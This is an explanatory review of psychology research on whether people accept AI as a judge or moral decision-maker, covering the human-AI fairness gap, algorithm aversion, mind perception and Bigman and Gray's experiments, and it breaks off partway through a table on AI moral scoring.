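# Beliefs in Uniquely Human Faculties and Public Acceptance of AI as a Judge

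## The question, the terms and how the studies work

Psychologists, lawyers and survey researchers study whether people will accept a machine's decisions about them, and why many would rather have a human decide. The term "judge" here covers the algorithms that already recommend criminal sentences in some US states, as well as software that marks essays, scores people's character or checks the work of other AI systems.

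In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave Americans a story about a 25-year-old who robs a bank and waves a gun at the teller to hurry her up. The teller has a heart attack and dies. The robber did not know she was in poor health. He pleads guilty to manslaughter, which carries five to fifteen years, and gets the maximum. Some participants read that a judge had set the sentence and others that an algorithm had. The story described both as highly competent. Participants then rated their agreement that the procedure was fair on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.97 for the judge and 4.42 for the algorithm.

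The crime and the sentence were identical, so the half-point difference comes from who decided. Researchers call this difference the human-AI fairness gap. It measures how much lower people rate the procedural fairness of a decision (how fair the way of reaching it seems, apart from its outcome) when an AI makes it instead of a human. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found the gap again in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, in experiments with 7,651 people. The gap is modest, and the algorithm's rating of 4.42 is still above the midpoint of the scale, so the average reader leaned slightly towards calling its procedure fair.

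### The argument people may be making

Why the half point? One possibility is that readers carry around an argument like this, mostly without stating it:

1. Judging a person well takes a certain faculty, such as feeling, conscience or an eye for the individual case.
2. Machines lack that faculty and cannot gain it.
3. So machines should not judge people.

A folk theory is an everyday, mostly unstated account of how something works, and this would be a folk theory of minds, machines and judging. Its claim about what machines lack is the human-uniqueness belief, the belief that some faculties belong to humans alone and that nobody can reproduce them in a machine. Chen and colleagues themselves made a version of the argument before running their experiment, writing that "some uniquely human qualities, such as empathy" seem necessary for the parties to feel heard.

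The conclusion depends on both premises. A person can be certain that software feels nothing and still be glad to have it grade a multiple-choice test, because grading one takes no feeling. Another person can believe that a judge must have compassion and still accept an AI judge, if they think an AI could come to have it. The words "cannot gain" matter because someone who thinks machines only lack the faculty so far should become more accepting of AI judges as AI improves, while someone who thinks machines can never have it has no reason to. So a survey showing that people find machines cold does not by itself explain why they refuse machines as judges.

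There are four rival explanations, and none of them needs a belief about human uniqueness.

Readers may doubt an algorithm's accuracy even when a story describes it as highly accurate. People also expect machines to make fewer errors than human experts. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a representative German sample who guessed that human experts are wrong 20 to 30% of the time when they predict loan defaults or reoffending, but who wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time.

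People may also see no one to hold responsible for an AI judge's rulings. Bonnefon and colleagues report that people do get angry at machines and blame them, but a machine is unaffected by anger or punishment. A defendant who wants somebody to answer for a bad ruling isn't objecting to the machine's lack of feeling or conscience.

The simplest alternative to explaining resistance to AI judges by beliefs in uniquely human faculties is that AI judges are unfamiliar. Few people have had an algorithm settle a dispute of theirs. Most people got used to weather forecasts from computer models over decades.

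The last rival explanation is distrust of the makers and owners of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that trust in an AI system depends partly on trust in its developers and the institution that uses it. Someone who thinks poorly of the courts or of technology companies may rate an AI judge lower for that reason.

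These explanations can all be true together, but they imply different ways to reduce reluctance. Proof that the AI is more accurate should reassure people who worry about mistakes, and a named official who answers for the ruling should reassure people who want accountability. Unfamiliarity should fade with time, and distrust of the AI's owner should ease if the owner changes. If reluctance survives all of these changes, belief in uniquely human faculties becomes a much more likely explanation.

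### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

Psychologists came to the subject through forecasting, where a machine's accuracy is easy to check. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the phenomenon its name. Its "algorithm" was a statistical formula, very different from today's AI, that used test scores, work experience and similar data to predict, for example, how well business school applicants would do as students.

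In the first of five studies, 361 people took the role of admissions officer. Some watched the formula make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each one, some made the predictions themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the formula's forecasts or their own would decide a cash bonus of up to $10. The formula was more accurate than the humans in all five studies. Human forecasters' errors were 15 to 29% larger on the admissions task and 90 to 97% larger on a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. People who had seen the formula make predictions, including errors, chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human.

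Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare themselves with the formula on particular skills, and the answers roughly outline the folk theory. People thought the formula was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes. They thought humans were better at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and finding underappreciated candidates. They also rated humans higher on "treating each student individually", but when the items were states instead of students, they no longer did, and in the larger study they rated the formula higher. So the belief that machines miss the individual case seems to arise when the case is a person. Psychologists later named a closely related belief uniqueness neglect, the expectation that a machine will treat everyone alike and miss what is particular to oneself.

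After 2015 the term "algorithm aversion" spread and its meaning became less clear. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collected two dozen published definitions and found that they fell into two groups. The loose definition covers any general disapproval of algorithms. The strict one, which Filiz and colleagues favour, covers only people who know that the algorithm does better and reject it anyway.

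Their own experiment meets the strict definition by design. Participants chose between an algorithm that succeeds 70% of the time and a human expert who succeeds 60% of the time, and earned €4 if the service succeeded. Choosing the human therefore cost them 40 cents on average. Each participant saw one of six settings, including weather forecasts, recipe selection, medical scans and the assessment of criminal case files. The odds were the same in every setting, but people chose the human more often when the consequences were more serious.

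The distinction matters for judging because only the strict definition rules out the rival explanation that people doubt the algorithm's accuracy. John Smith's readers had no reason to think the algorithm better than the judge, so their half-point gap is aversion only in the loose sense. In medicine, *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed a well-known set of experiments that had been taken to show that patients always prefer a human. Patients preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equal records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it did better. Their preference for a human was real but weak, which is a reason not to read too much into results like Smith's.

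Even the 2015 result is narrower than the general distrust of algorithms that other researchers had cited it to prove. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people in its control groups, who had not seen the formula make mistakes, chose the formula more often than they chose the human. Logg and colleagues then ran six experiments and found the reverse of distrust. People gave more weight to advice because a machine produced it, a pattern the paper calls algorithm appreciation.

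Their measure is a simple fraction. A person makes an estimate, sees some advice and makes a second estimate, and

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Weight on advice is 0 when a person ignores the advice and 1 when they adopt it outright. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. All of them saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. Weight on advice averaged 0.45 among people told that the number came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told that it came from other people. The pattern held for song rankings and for guesses about romantic attraction. It faded when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own estimate, and among professional forecasters. Logg and colleagues also asked researchers to predict the outcome, and those researchers expected aversion to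 the algorithm.

### Tasks that seem to need a human

Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences between the tasks. A guess at a stranger's weight can be checked against the true weight, but there is no correct sentence for John Smith, or at least none that anyone can verify.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) tested this idea directly and found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. They reported four online lab studies with more than 1,400 participants and two online field studies with more than 56,000. Their explanation is close to the three-step argument. In *Let the Machine Decide*, their summary for marketers, they wrote that people believe humans and machines share logic but machines lack emotion, and so expect machines to do badly wherever humans rely on intuition or feeling.

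How objective a task seems can change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a field test in which more people clicked on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it presented dating as a matter of quantifiable data. Making algorithms seem more human-like in their emotions also made people more willing to use them for subjective tasks. This second result is better evidence that belief in uniquely human faculties affects acceptance, because the researchers directly changed how people perceived such a faculty in algorithms. It also suggests that an experiment could shift the belief, at least in 2019.

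Findings from marketing studies of dating advice may not apply to criminal courts, and later findings are more mixed. Biały and colleagues conclude from their 251 studies that attitudes depend heavily on the domain, with more support where AI seems to add to human capacity and more scepticism where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten rights. This broadly fits what Castelo and colleagues would predict, although concern about civil liberties is different from concern that AI lacks feeling. *In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 paper, reports preliminary findings that people split about evenly between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their preference.

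*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes more clearly than older work between two reasons people may reject an algorithm: they believe it is less able, or they dislike choosing one whatever its ability. Participants in the experiment evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information on whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and showed no systematic preference for the human answers. Belief in uniquely human faculties can underlie either reason. Someone might argue that a machine will misjudge a remorseful defendant because it cannot feel remorse, which is a claim about ability that better results could refute. Someone else might argue that a thing that cannot feel has no business judging those who can, an objection that would stand however accurate the machine was.

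### What people think is in a machine's mind

To test either claim, researchers need to measure how much mind people see in a machine. Judging that another being has a mind is called mind perception, and the usual way of measuring it goes back to Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants in that study saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and answered questions about many mental faculties, such as whether each entity could feel afraid. Their answers varied along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan and control oneself. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, for instance pain, fear or pleasure.

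People placed the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, but its experience at about the level of a dead person. Other psychologists have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions, but later work on robots has supported the two-dimensional model, and most studies of AI use it.

Ladak and colleagues repeated the exercise with 975 Americans and 14 real AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, had the highest agency score of the systems at 39, compared with 94 for an adult human. The highest experience score among the systems was 17, for a robot puppy, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. The survey used two questions per scale and two-sentence descriptions, so it measures first impressions, but as in 2007, AI scored higher on agency than on experience.

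The distinction between agency and experience makes the three-step argument more precise, because "machines lack what judging takes" could mean that they lack either one. Judging requires agency if it is mostly careful weighing and self-control, and experience if it depends on compassion. People attribute a fair amount of agency to machines but almost no experience. Attention to the individual case doesn't fit neatly on either scale.

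A second distinction is between moral agents and moral patients. A moral agent can do right or wrong and be held responsible. A moral patient can be wronged and has interests that count, a standing called moral status. In a courtroom, the judge acts as the agent and the defendant is the patient. We treat an AI as an agent when we ask whether it may sentence John Smith, and as a patient when we ask whether it would be wrong to mistreat it. Bonnefon and colleagues stress that agency and patiency are both matters of degree, and that researchers can describe how people see machines without taking a view on what machines are.

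In the standard theory, people see something as a moral agent if they perceive agency in it, and as a moral patient if they perceive experience in it. Ladak and colleagues found both links among AI systems, but experience counted for about as much as agency when people judged how responsible an AI was. Among the AI systems, a Tesla with self-driving software scored highest on moral agency, at 55, although Cicero scored higher on planning and self-control. People rated a corporation only slightly above the robot puppy on feeling, yet held it far more responsible than any of the AI systems, which suggests that feeling is not a strict requirement for being held responsible.

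### Reading a vignette experiment

Most of the evidence on AI judges comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly give people different versions of a short story and ask them to rate it. The John Smith study is typical. It used three stories (a refund for a damaged camera, bail, and the manslaughter sentence) and varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or hard to follow, for 24 versions in all. Each of the 1,710 participants read one version, and nobody was asked to compare a human judge with a machine.

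Randomly assigned groups should be alike on average in age, politics and fondness for technology, so if one group rates the procedure lower, the change in the story caused it. Ordinary opinion surveys cannot show cause in this way, but they are far more common. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys, and 12.4% were survey experiments.

This method has two limitations. First, a person with fifteen years at stake might care about different things than someone reading about John Smith. Second, the word "algorithm" changes several beliefs at once. A reader may assume that an algorithm has less feeling, makes more errors, leaves nobody to blame and has a company behind it. The experiment shows that the word lowers the rating, but not which of those beliefs is responsible.

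Mediation analysis is the usual attempt to find out. It is a statistical claim that one thing affects another by way of a third. Take an invented example. People rate how acceptable a decision is, and the average is 5.0 when a human makes it and 3.5 when a machine does, a gap of 1.5. They also rate the decider's mind, and the machine comes out 3 points lower. Among people who read the same version, each extra point of perceived mind goes with 0.3 more acceptability. Then

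1.5 = (3 × 0.3) + 0.6.

So perceived mind accounts for 0.9 of the gap, or 60%, but not for the remaining 0.6. A researcher would report that it "partially mediates" the effect.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran a real analysis of this kind. Seeing the formula perform lowered people's confidence in it, and people with less confidence were more likely to choose the human forecaster. Confidence in the human forecaster explained none of the effect on people's choices. Some of that effect remained after the researchers accounted for confidence, as the 0.6 did in the invented case.

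Random assignment decided who read about a machine, so the 1.5-point gap and the 3-point drop in perceived mind are solid. But nobody was randomly assigned to see more or less mind in the decider, so the 0.3 is only a correlation. A person who dislikes AI in general may rate it low on both mind and acceptability, with neither rating causing the other. Someone else may decide first that a machine should not be a judge and then rate its mind low to justify that view. If perceived accuracy was not measured, the correlation could also reflect that. If the true effect of a point of perceived mind is 0.1 and general dislike accounts for the rest of the correlation, the data would look the same, but perceived mind would explain only 0.3 of the 1.5-point gap.

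The better test is to randomly assign the suspected cause as well. Researchers give some people, but not others, reason to see more mind in the machine, then check whether acceptance changes. Castelo and colleagues did something like this when they made algorithms seem more emotionally human-like. Some doubt remains, because a machine that seems warmer may also seem more competent.

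## Nine experiments on machines making moral decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, ran nine experiments to test whether people want machines to decide matters of life, death and liberty, and whether people object to them because they seem to lack minds. Gray had helped devise the agency and experience scales a decade earlier. The participants were online workers in the United States and Canada who earned 20 or 30 cents for reading a short story and answering questions about it.

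In most of the studies, each participant read about one decision-maker, either a human or a machine, and rated three statements from 1 to 5: that it was appropriate for this decision-maker to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it "should be forbidden" from making them (reverse-scored). The average measures permissibility, meaning how far participants thought the decision-maker should be allowed to make such decisions, so a participant could think a decision was correct and still give a low rating.

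### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

The driving story had the least detail. Readers learned only that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them in a new car model. In the parole story, the decision-maker was either a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives, or CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions.

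In the surgery story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. In the drone story, either Colonel Jones or CompNet fires a missile into a crowded Baghdad suburb where a terrorist is hiding. The missile misses him and kills four children on their way to school.

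The table gives the average ratings. Its last column shows how much of the gap remains after a mediation analysis removes the part associated with perceived mind.

| Study | Decision and outcome | People recruited | Human | Machine | Gap | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving, no outcome given | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 | not measured |
| 2 | Parole, no outcome given | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.64 |
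| 3 | Surgery, child dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 | none |
| 4 | Drone strike, children die | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 | 0.22 |
| 4, repeated | Same, with no mention of compassion | 243 | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| 5 | Drone strike, fails or succeeds | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 | 0.38 |
| 6 | Surgery, child recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 | none |

In the last column only the 0.64 for parole and the 0.38 in study 5 are statistically distinguishable from zero.

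Measured by Cohen's *d*, which divides a gap by the typical spread of the ratings, these gaps ran from 0.62 for the successful surgery to 1.61 for parole. Researchers usually call 0.8 large. The parole gap covered about 40% of its rating scale, while the half-point gap over the bank robber's sentence covered about 9% of its own. This may be partly because the robot-court readers rated how fair a procedure was, and their story guaranteed that the algorithm was competent. Readers of the parole story were asked whether CompNet should be allowed to do the job at all, and knew nothing about how well it did it.

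Bigman and Gray recognized that readers might expect machines to decide badly, so they wrote endings for the later stories. In study 5, half the readers learned that the missile killed the terrorist and left a few bystanders with minor injuries. This success raised the average rating from 2.37 to 3.08 but did not reliably change the colonel's advantage over the computer. Because that ending still included injuries, study 6 returned to Jason, who this time survives and regains control of his body. HealthComp still scored 0.72 below the doctor.

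A happy ending removes doubt only about whether HealthComp made the right decision for Jason, though. The statements are about "these decisions" in general, so a reader can be glad for Jason and still worry about the next child.

### Thinking and feeling

In studies 2 to 6, people also rated two aspects of the decision-maker's mind, agency and experience, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the parole story, CompNet got 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the committee got 3.88 and 3.70. Machines scored near the minimum on experience in all five studies, between 1.08 and 1.26.

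The stories in studies 3 to 5 described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", so the low scores are unsurprising. The drone study therefore had to be repeated without that phrase. The machine's experience score was still low, at 1.08, so readers already believed the machine lacked feelings. The parole story had also said nothing about the computer's feelings.

According to the mediation analysis, people's perception that machines lack a full mind explained all or most of the gap between how permissible they found moral decisions made by machines and by humans. After controlling for perceived agency and experience, no gap remained in the surgery studies, and about 40% of it remained in the parole study.

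The results are less consistent on whether thinking (agency) or feeling (experience) accounts for more of the gap. Perceived experience accounted for more than agency in the failed surgery and in all the drone studies. When the surgery succeeded, agency accounted for 0.66 of a point and experience for an amount indistinguishable from zero. For parole, the case closest to judging, the article reports 0.78 of a point for agency and 0.18 for experience, which would make a parole board's work mostly a matter of thinking. But the two labels look swapped, because the figure labelled agency has a standard error (a measure of an estimate's uncertainty) three times that of the other, while experience has the larger standard error in all the article's other comparisons of a human with a machine. If they are swapped, feeling accounts for most of the parole gap as well.

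Either way, these are correlations among people who read the same story, so, as with any such mediation analysis, they don't establish causation. The parole study had the further problem that few readers could miss its hints that feelings mattered. Its story listed the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony among the things a decision depends on, and people rated the decider's compassion, empathy and guilt just before rating how permissible it was for that decider to make the decision.

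The experiments did not test the other rival explanations. Readers never learned who would be responsible for a wrong decision by CompNet or HealthComp. The government owned CompNet, so distrust of the government could have lowered its score. Unfamiliarity could also have played a part, since nobody in 2018 had much experience of a computer deciding on surgery. Bigman and Gray also acknowledged that they had not compared these decisions with nonmoral ones, for which people might have rated the machines lower too.

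### Advice and expertise

The last three studies tried to make the machine more acceptable. All three used the story of Jason.

Study 7 asked 100 people to choose who should decide. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones, and 64 chose Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp. This hybrid procedure, in which an AI recommends and a human has the final say, was the only arrangement involving the machine that most people wanted. It is hard to measure how much it reduced aversion to the machine, because the study had no comparison group that chose without the option of advice. The 32 who chose Dr Jones alone did not want the machine even as an adviser the doctor could ignore.

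Expertise made the biggest difference, but only when people could see that the machine had the better record. In study 9, 201 people had to choose between a doctor, Dr Jones, and a machine, HealthComp. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% picked the machine. When the machine had a 95% success rate and the doctor still had 75%, 72% picked the machine. Most people were therefore willing to trust a child's life to a machine they believed had no feelings. The other 28% chose the doctor, who failed five times as often, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

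The effect disappeared when people saw only one decider. Another 482 people read about either Dr Jones or HealthComp, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and all of them learned that doctors averaged 75%. Expertise made no reliable difference to permissibility ratings. The machine with the 95% success rate scored 2.63 and the doctor with the 75% rate scored 2.94, a difference just short of statistical significance. In real life, too, almost everyone who encounters an AI decision-maker has no human alternative or pair of success rates to compare.

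### Changing the mind instead of measuring it

Study 8 is the most direct test of the folk theory, because Bigman and Gray tried to give the machine the faculty that people said it lacked. They played recordings of HealthComp to 240 people. In one, an expressionless computer voice said it had no emotions, and in the other, an expressive voice said it could feel them.

The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95. Permissibility rose from 2.29 to 2.43, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Even if the 0.14-point rise is real, it is less than a fifth of the gap in either of the earlier surgery studies.

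That looks bad for the folk theory, but the test was weak. A score of 1.95 is still far below the 3.96 that Dr Jones got in the failed-surgery study, so the recording took the machine less than a third of the way to a human. In that same study each extra point of perceived experience went with about 0.26 of a point of permissibility. If that link were fully causal, the recording should have added

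0.81 × 0.26 ≈ 0.21.

Study 8 estimated an effect of 0.14, but with 240 people the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 0.1 to a rise of about 0.4, so the study could not have shown whether the theory was correct.

Bigman and Gray read the result differently. Their analysis suggested that the expressive voice raised acceptance by making the machine seem to have more of a mind, but lowered it in some other way. They guessed that people find a computer with feelings creepy. If so, giving a machine the feelings people fault it for lacking may make them less willing to accept it.

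They had more success changing how much mind people saw in a human. In an extra experiment, 485 people read about a Colonel Jones deciding on a risky drone strike, with either high or low agency and either high or low experience (the capacity to feel). High agency raised the permissibility of his making the decision from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. With random assignment, these results are solid evidence that people want someone who makes such decisions to be able to feel. A lack of feeling may not count equally against a computer, though, because a colonel without compassion sounds dangerous, while lacking compassion is normal for a computer.

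A later experiment did vary both faculties in a machine, but it measured how people judged the machine's actions. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) gave 625 British participants a description of "Alice", who was either a human or one of four machines that combined high or low agency with high or low experience. The participants then read nine stories in which Alice does something questionable, such as digging up an unmarked grave with an excavator or rating university applicants with a bias against minorities, and rated how harmful, intentional and wrong each act was.

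From these ratings Zhang and colleagues worked out how perceived harm (H) and intention (I) combine into wrongness (W), all on scales from 0 to 1:

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- High-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI
- Low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

For an accident with maximum harm and no intention (H = 1, I = 0), the formulas give a wrongness of 0.37 for the human, 0.41 for the high-agency machine and 0.58 for the low-agency machine. For severe, deliberate harm (H = 1, I = 1), the order reverses, and the scores are 0.96, 0.95 and 0.80 respectively. People judge a machine by its results if it seems unable to plan, but much as they would judge a person if it seems able to. Across all combinations of harm and intention, high agency cut the average gap between judgements of machines and of humans from 0.068 to 0.030. Describing the machine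 as able to feel had no effect that held up in both versions of the analysis.

This is causal evidence that descriptions of a machine's mind, specifically of its agency, change moral judgement. It does not show that agency makes people accept machines as decision-makers. A person might excuse a robot's honest mistake exactly as they would a human driver's and still not want the robot to drive. The design may also have favoured agency, since every story was about an action, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that particular feelings such as guilt and remorse might matter even though experience in general did not. Those might be the feelings people care about in a judge.

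### After chatbots became common

Nobody seems to have rerun the nine studies since ChatGPT made talking to an AI an everyday event. This is a serious gap, because a participant in 2018 had to imagine HealthComp, whereas one today has probably asked a chatbot for advice. The basic pattern of mind perception has lasted, though. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, people generally see chatbots as having moderate agency and minimal experience.

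The experiments most similar to the original studies use driving and other moral dilemmas. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, people saw more moral agency in a human driver than in an AI, except in one case where both followed a moral rule and saved the driver. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which people called the human's decision more moral and blamed the AI more for the same choice, yet rated the two choices equally permissible. That is weaker resistance than in 2018, but these people rated whether a choice was permissible, while the earlier participants were asked whether the machine should be choosing.

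People's resistance mostly disappears when they judge what an AI writes about morality. Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, reported that people often preferred AI answers to moral dilemmas and found them more virtuous and trustworthy. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), which Gray co-wrote, found what its title states. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people told AI justifications from human ones more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and showed no overall preference when asked which they agreed with. These findings don't outright contradict the 2018 results, because good moral advice leaves the decision with the person who asked for it, and most people in study 7 were happy with a machine as an adviser.

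An experiment in which the AI itself gives the verdict is harder to reconcile with a general aversion. Yamamoto and Suzuki (2025), in *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements*, chose a case on which people have no firm view. An employee refuses to help a colleague who has a reputation for selfishness. The refusal could be seen as fair treatment of a free rider or as vindictive, and most participants rated it close to neutral.

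Participants then saw a manager's verdict on the employee. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, the researchers' own account of the work, reports that with a single manager, it made no significant difference whether the manager was a human or an AI. In a second experiment, participants saw two managers who disagreed. They preferred the AI's verdict to the human's only when the AI had called the refusal good and the human had called it bad. When the verdicts were reversed, they preferred neither. They also showed no clear preference when both managers were human or both were AIs.

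The researchers suggest that a human who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse retaliation, while the same approval from an AI seems impersonal. They did not measure what motives people inferred, so this is a guess. If it is right, the AI's lack of human feeling worked in its favour. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* describes a similar effect in an experiment where humans and AI systems redistributed earnings between two players. People tended to choose the AI as decider but were happier with the decisions that humans made. The researchers thought the AI seemed more objective because it lacked subjective judgement.

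In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore gave 804 people stories in which an AI picks up statistical signs of human prejudice, some framed to appeal to liberals and some to conservatives. Readers' trust in the AI's verdict depended about as much on how well it fitted their own values as on their general attitude to AI. The 2018 stories and the office dispute cannot separate the effect of readers' values from beliefs about machine minds, since a reader who would have operated on Jason may forgive whoever did.

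### Whether a smarter machine is a better one

The folk theory depends on the belief that machines cannot gain the missing faculty. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) gives reason to doubt that people hold this belief. The paper examines the orthogonality thesis, the claim in AI safety that an agent's intelligence and its goals are independent, so a more intelligent machine is not necessarily kinder. Participants in its nine preregistered studies, 3,895 people in total, assumed the opposite.

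The most informative studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. Participants learned that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever these were. In one study with 362 people, OmegaAI or Tom went from very low to superhuman intelligence, OmegaAI through a machine learning breakthrough and Tom through a pill. Before and after the change, participants rated moral competence, which covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining judgements. They also rated moral motivation, which covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

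It is reasonable to expect a more capable mind to understand moral norms better, and ratings of competence rose by about 2.4 points on a 7-point scale for both Tom and OmegaAI. But ratings of motivation also rose, by roughly 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. People told only that a machine had become better at reaching its goals concluded that it also cared more about others. Trust rose a lot for OmegaAI and not at all for Tom. The results for perceived danger were less consistent. In a later study, people expected greater intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

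Motivation to avoid harm and be fair is close to what most people mean by conscience, one of the faculties supposed to set human judges apart. These participants attributed this motivation to a machine on very little evidence. They did not say that it could feel, and nobody asked them whether it should decide a case. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, an earlier set of four studies with 2,604 people, found that the content of a machine's morals can also be a reason for distrust. People expected AI advisers to weigh total welfare more coldly than humans do, and they distrusted advisers who reason that way.

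The part of the 2018 explanation that still holds is mostly about feeling. People deny machines this faculty almost completely, and acceptance rose when researchers gave it to a human colonel. The only attempt to give it to a machine did not close the gap, but it hardly convinced anyone that the machine could feel. A warmer manner probably won't convince people either, since PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports that a warmer conversational style did not by itself make a chatbot seem more morally emotional. Stating plainly that an AI can feel works better. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), researchers described an AI as sentient, meaning able to feel, or as autonomous. The sentience description had a far larger effect on perceived mind, accounting for about 49% of the variation left over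 from other factors, against 11% for autonomy. Those experiments then asked how people should treat the AI. Using the same descriptions in the parole story, with CompNet as the decider, would test whether people want a judge that feels or a judge that is human.

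## Letting AI score people's moral character

An AI moral scoring system collects traces of someone's behaviour, online or offline, and turns them into a rating of the person's character. Unlike HealthComp and CompNet, which decided what should happen to people, a moral scorer only rates them and leaves others to act on the rating. Uber's star ratings are different because passengers do the judging and the software only averages their scores. Some tools already rate social media users for sexism or aggression. Governments could also score whole populations. The European Commission was still considering a ban on this in 2023, and the ban has since become part of the EU's AI Act.

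People may dislike having AI score their moral character because they think they are too unusual for it to judge accurately, a reason that has little to do with the AI's mind.

### The same worry about medical AI

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) first described this worry among patients. People were less willing to use health care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. Much of the reluctance came from uniqueness neglect, the fear that an AI would treat them like everyone else. Two of the researchers wrote that people see AI care as "suited to treat an average patient" (quoted in Healthcare IT News, *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI*).

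People who thought of themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. The resistance went away when the researchers described the care as personalized, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. The result for other patients is the most informative. Someone who thinks that diagnosis takes a faculty machines lack should worry about anybody's diagnosis, but these participants worried about their own. (They may also just have been less careful with other people's health.)

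Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, measured how resistance to AI weighs against other concerns. Participants chose repeatedly among three providers that differed in type, price ($20 to $60) and accuracy (81% to 87%). On average, a robotic provider lost about 30 points of appeal. The figure was 27 for accuracy and 2 for price. The penalty varied widely between people (standard deviation 52), so a sizeable minority probably preferred the robot.

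Later work casts some doubt on the idea that keeping a human in the loop is enough to make people accept AI. Han (2026), *Psychological Responses to and Acceptance of Medical AI*, reports an experiment modelled on the 2019 studies, in which a skin-cancer screening was done by a human, an AI or both. People trusted the human most, the pair less and the AI least, although their willingness to be screened differed only between the human and the AI alone. In *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, a national survey experiment in China, people's intention to see a family doctor held fairly steady at low levels of AI involvement and dropped sharply once the AI became the main decision-maker.

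### Do people accept scores they expect to be good?

*Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2023) extended the idea from health to character. In the first study, a representative sample of 446 people in the UK read that AI may soon measure personal traits from people's digital behaviour. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it would be for AI to measure each of 17 traits and how good AI would be at it. Ten of the traits were moral, of which seven were positive (such as loyalty and humility) and three negative (aggression, sexism and racism). The other seven were included for comparison.

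The last column of the table comes from the supplement to an earlier version, Purcell and Bonnefon's *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* (2022).

| Traits | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Expected quality, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, e.g. depression | 49% | 24% | 2.58 |
| Moral | 40% | 26% | 2.70 |
| Other, e.g. leadership | 35% | 29% | 2.97 |

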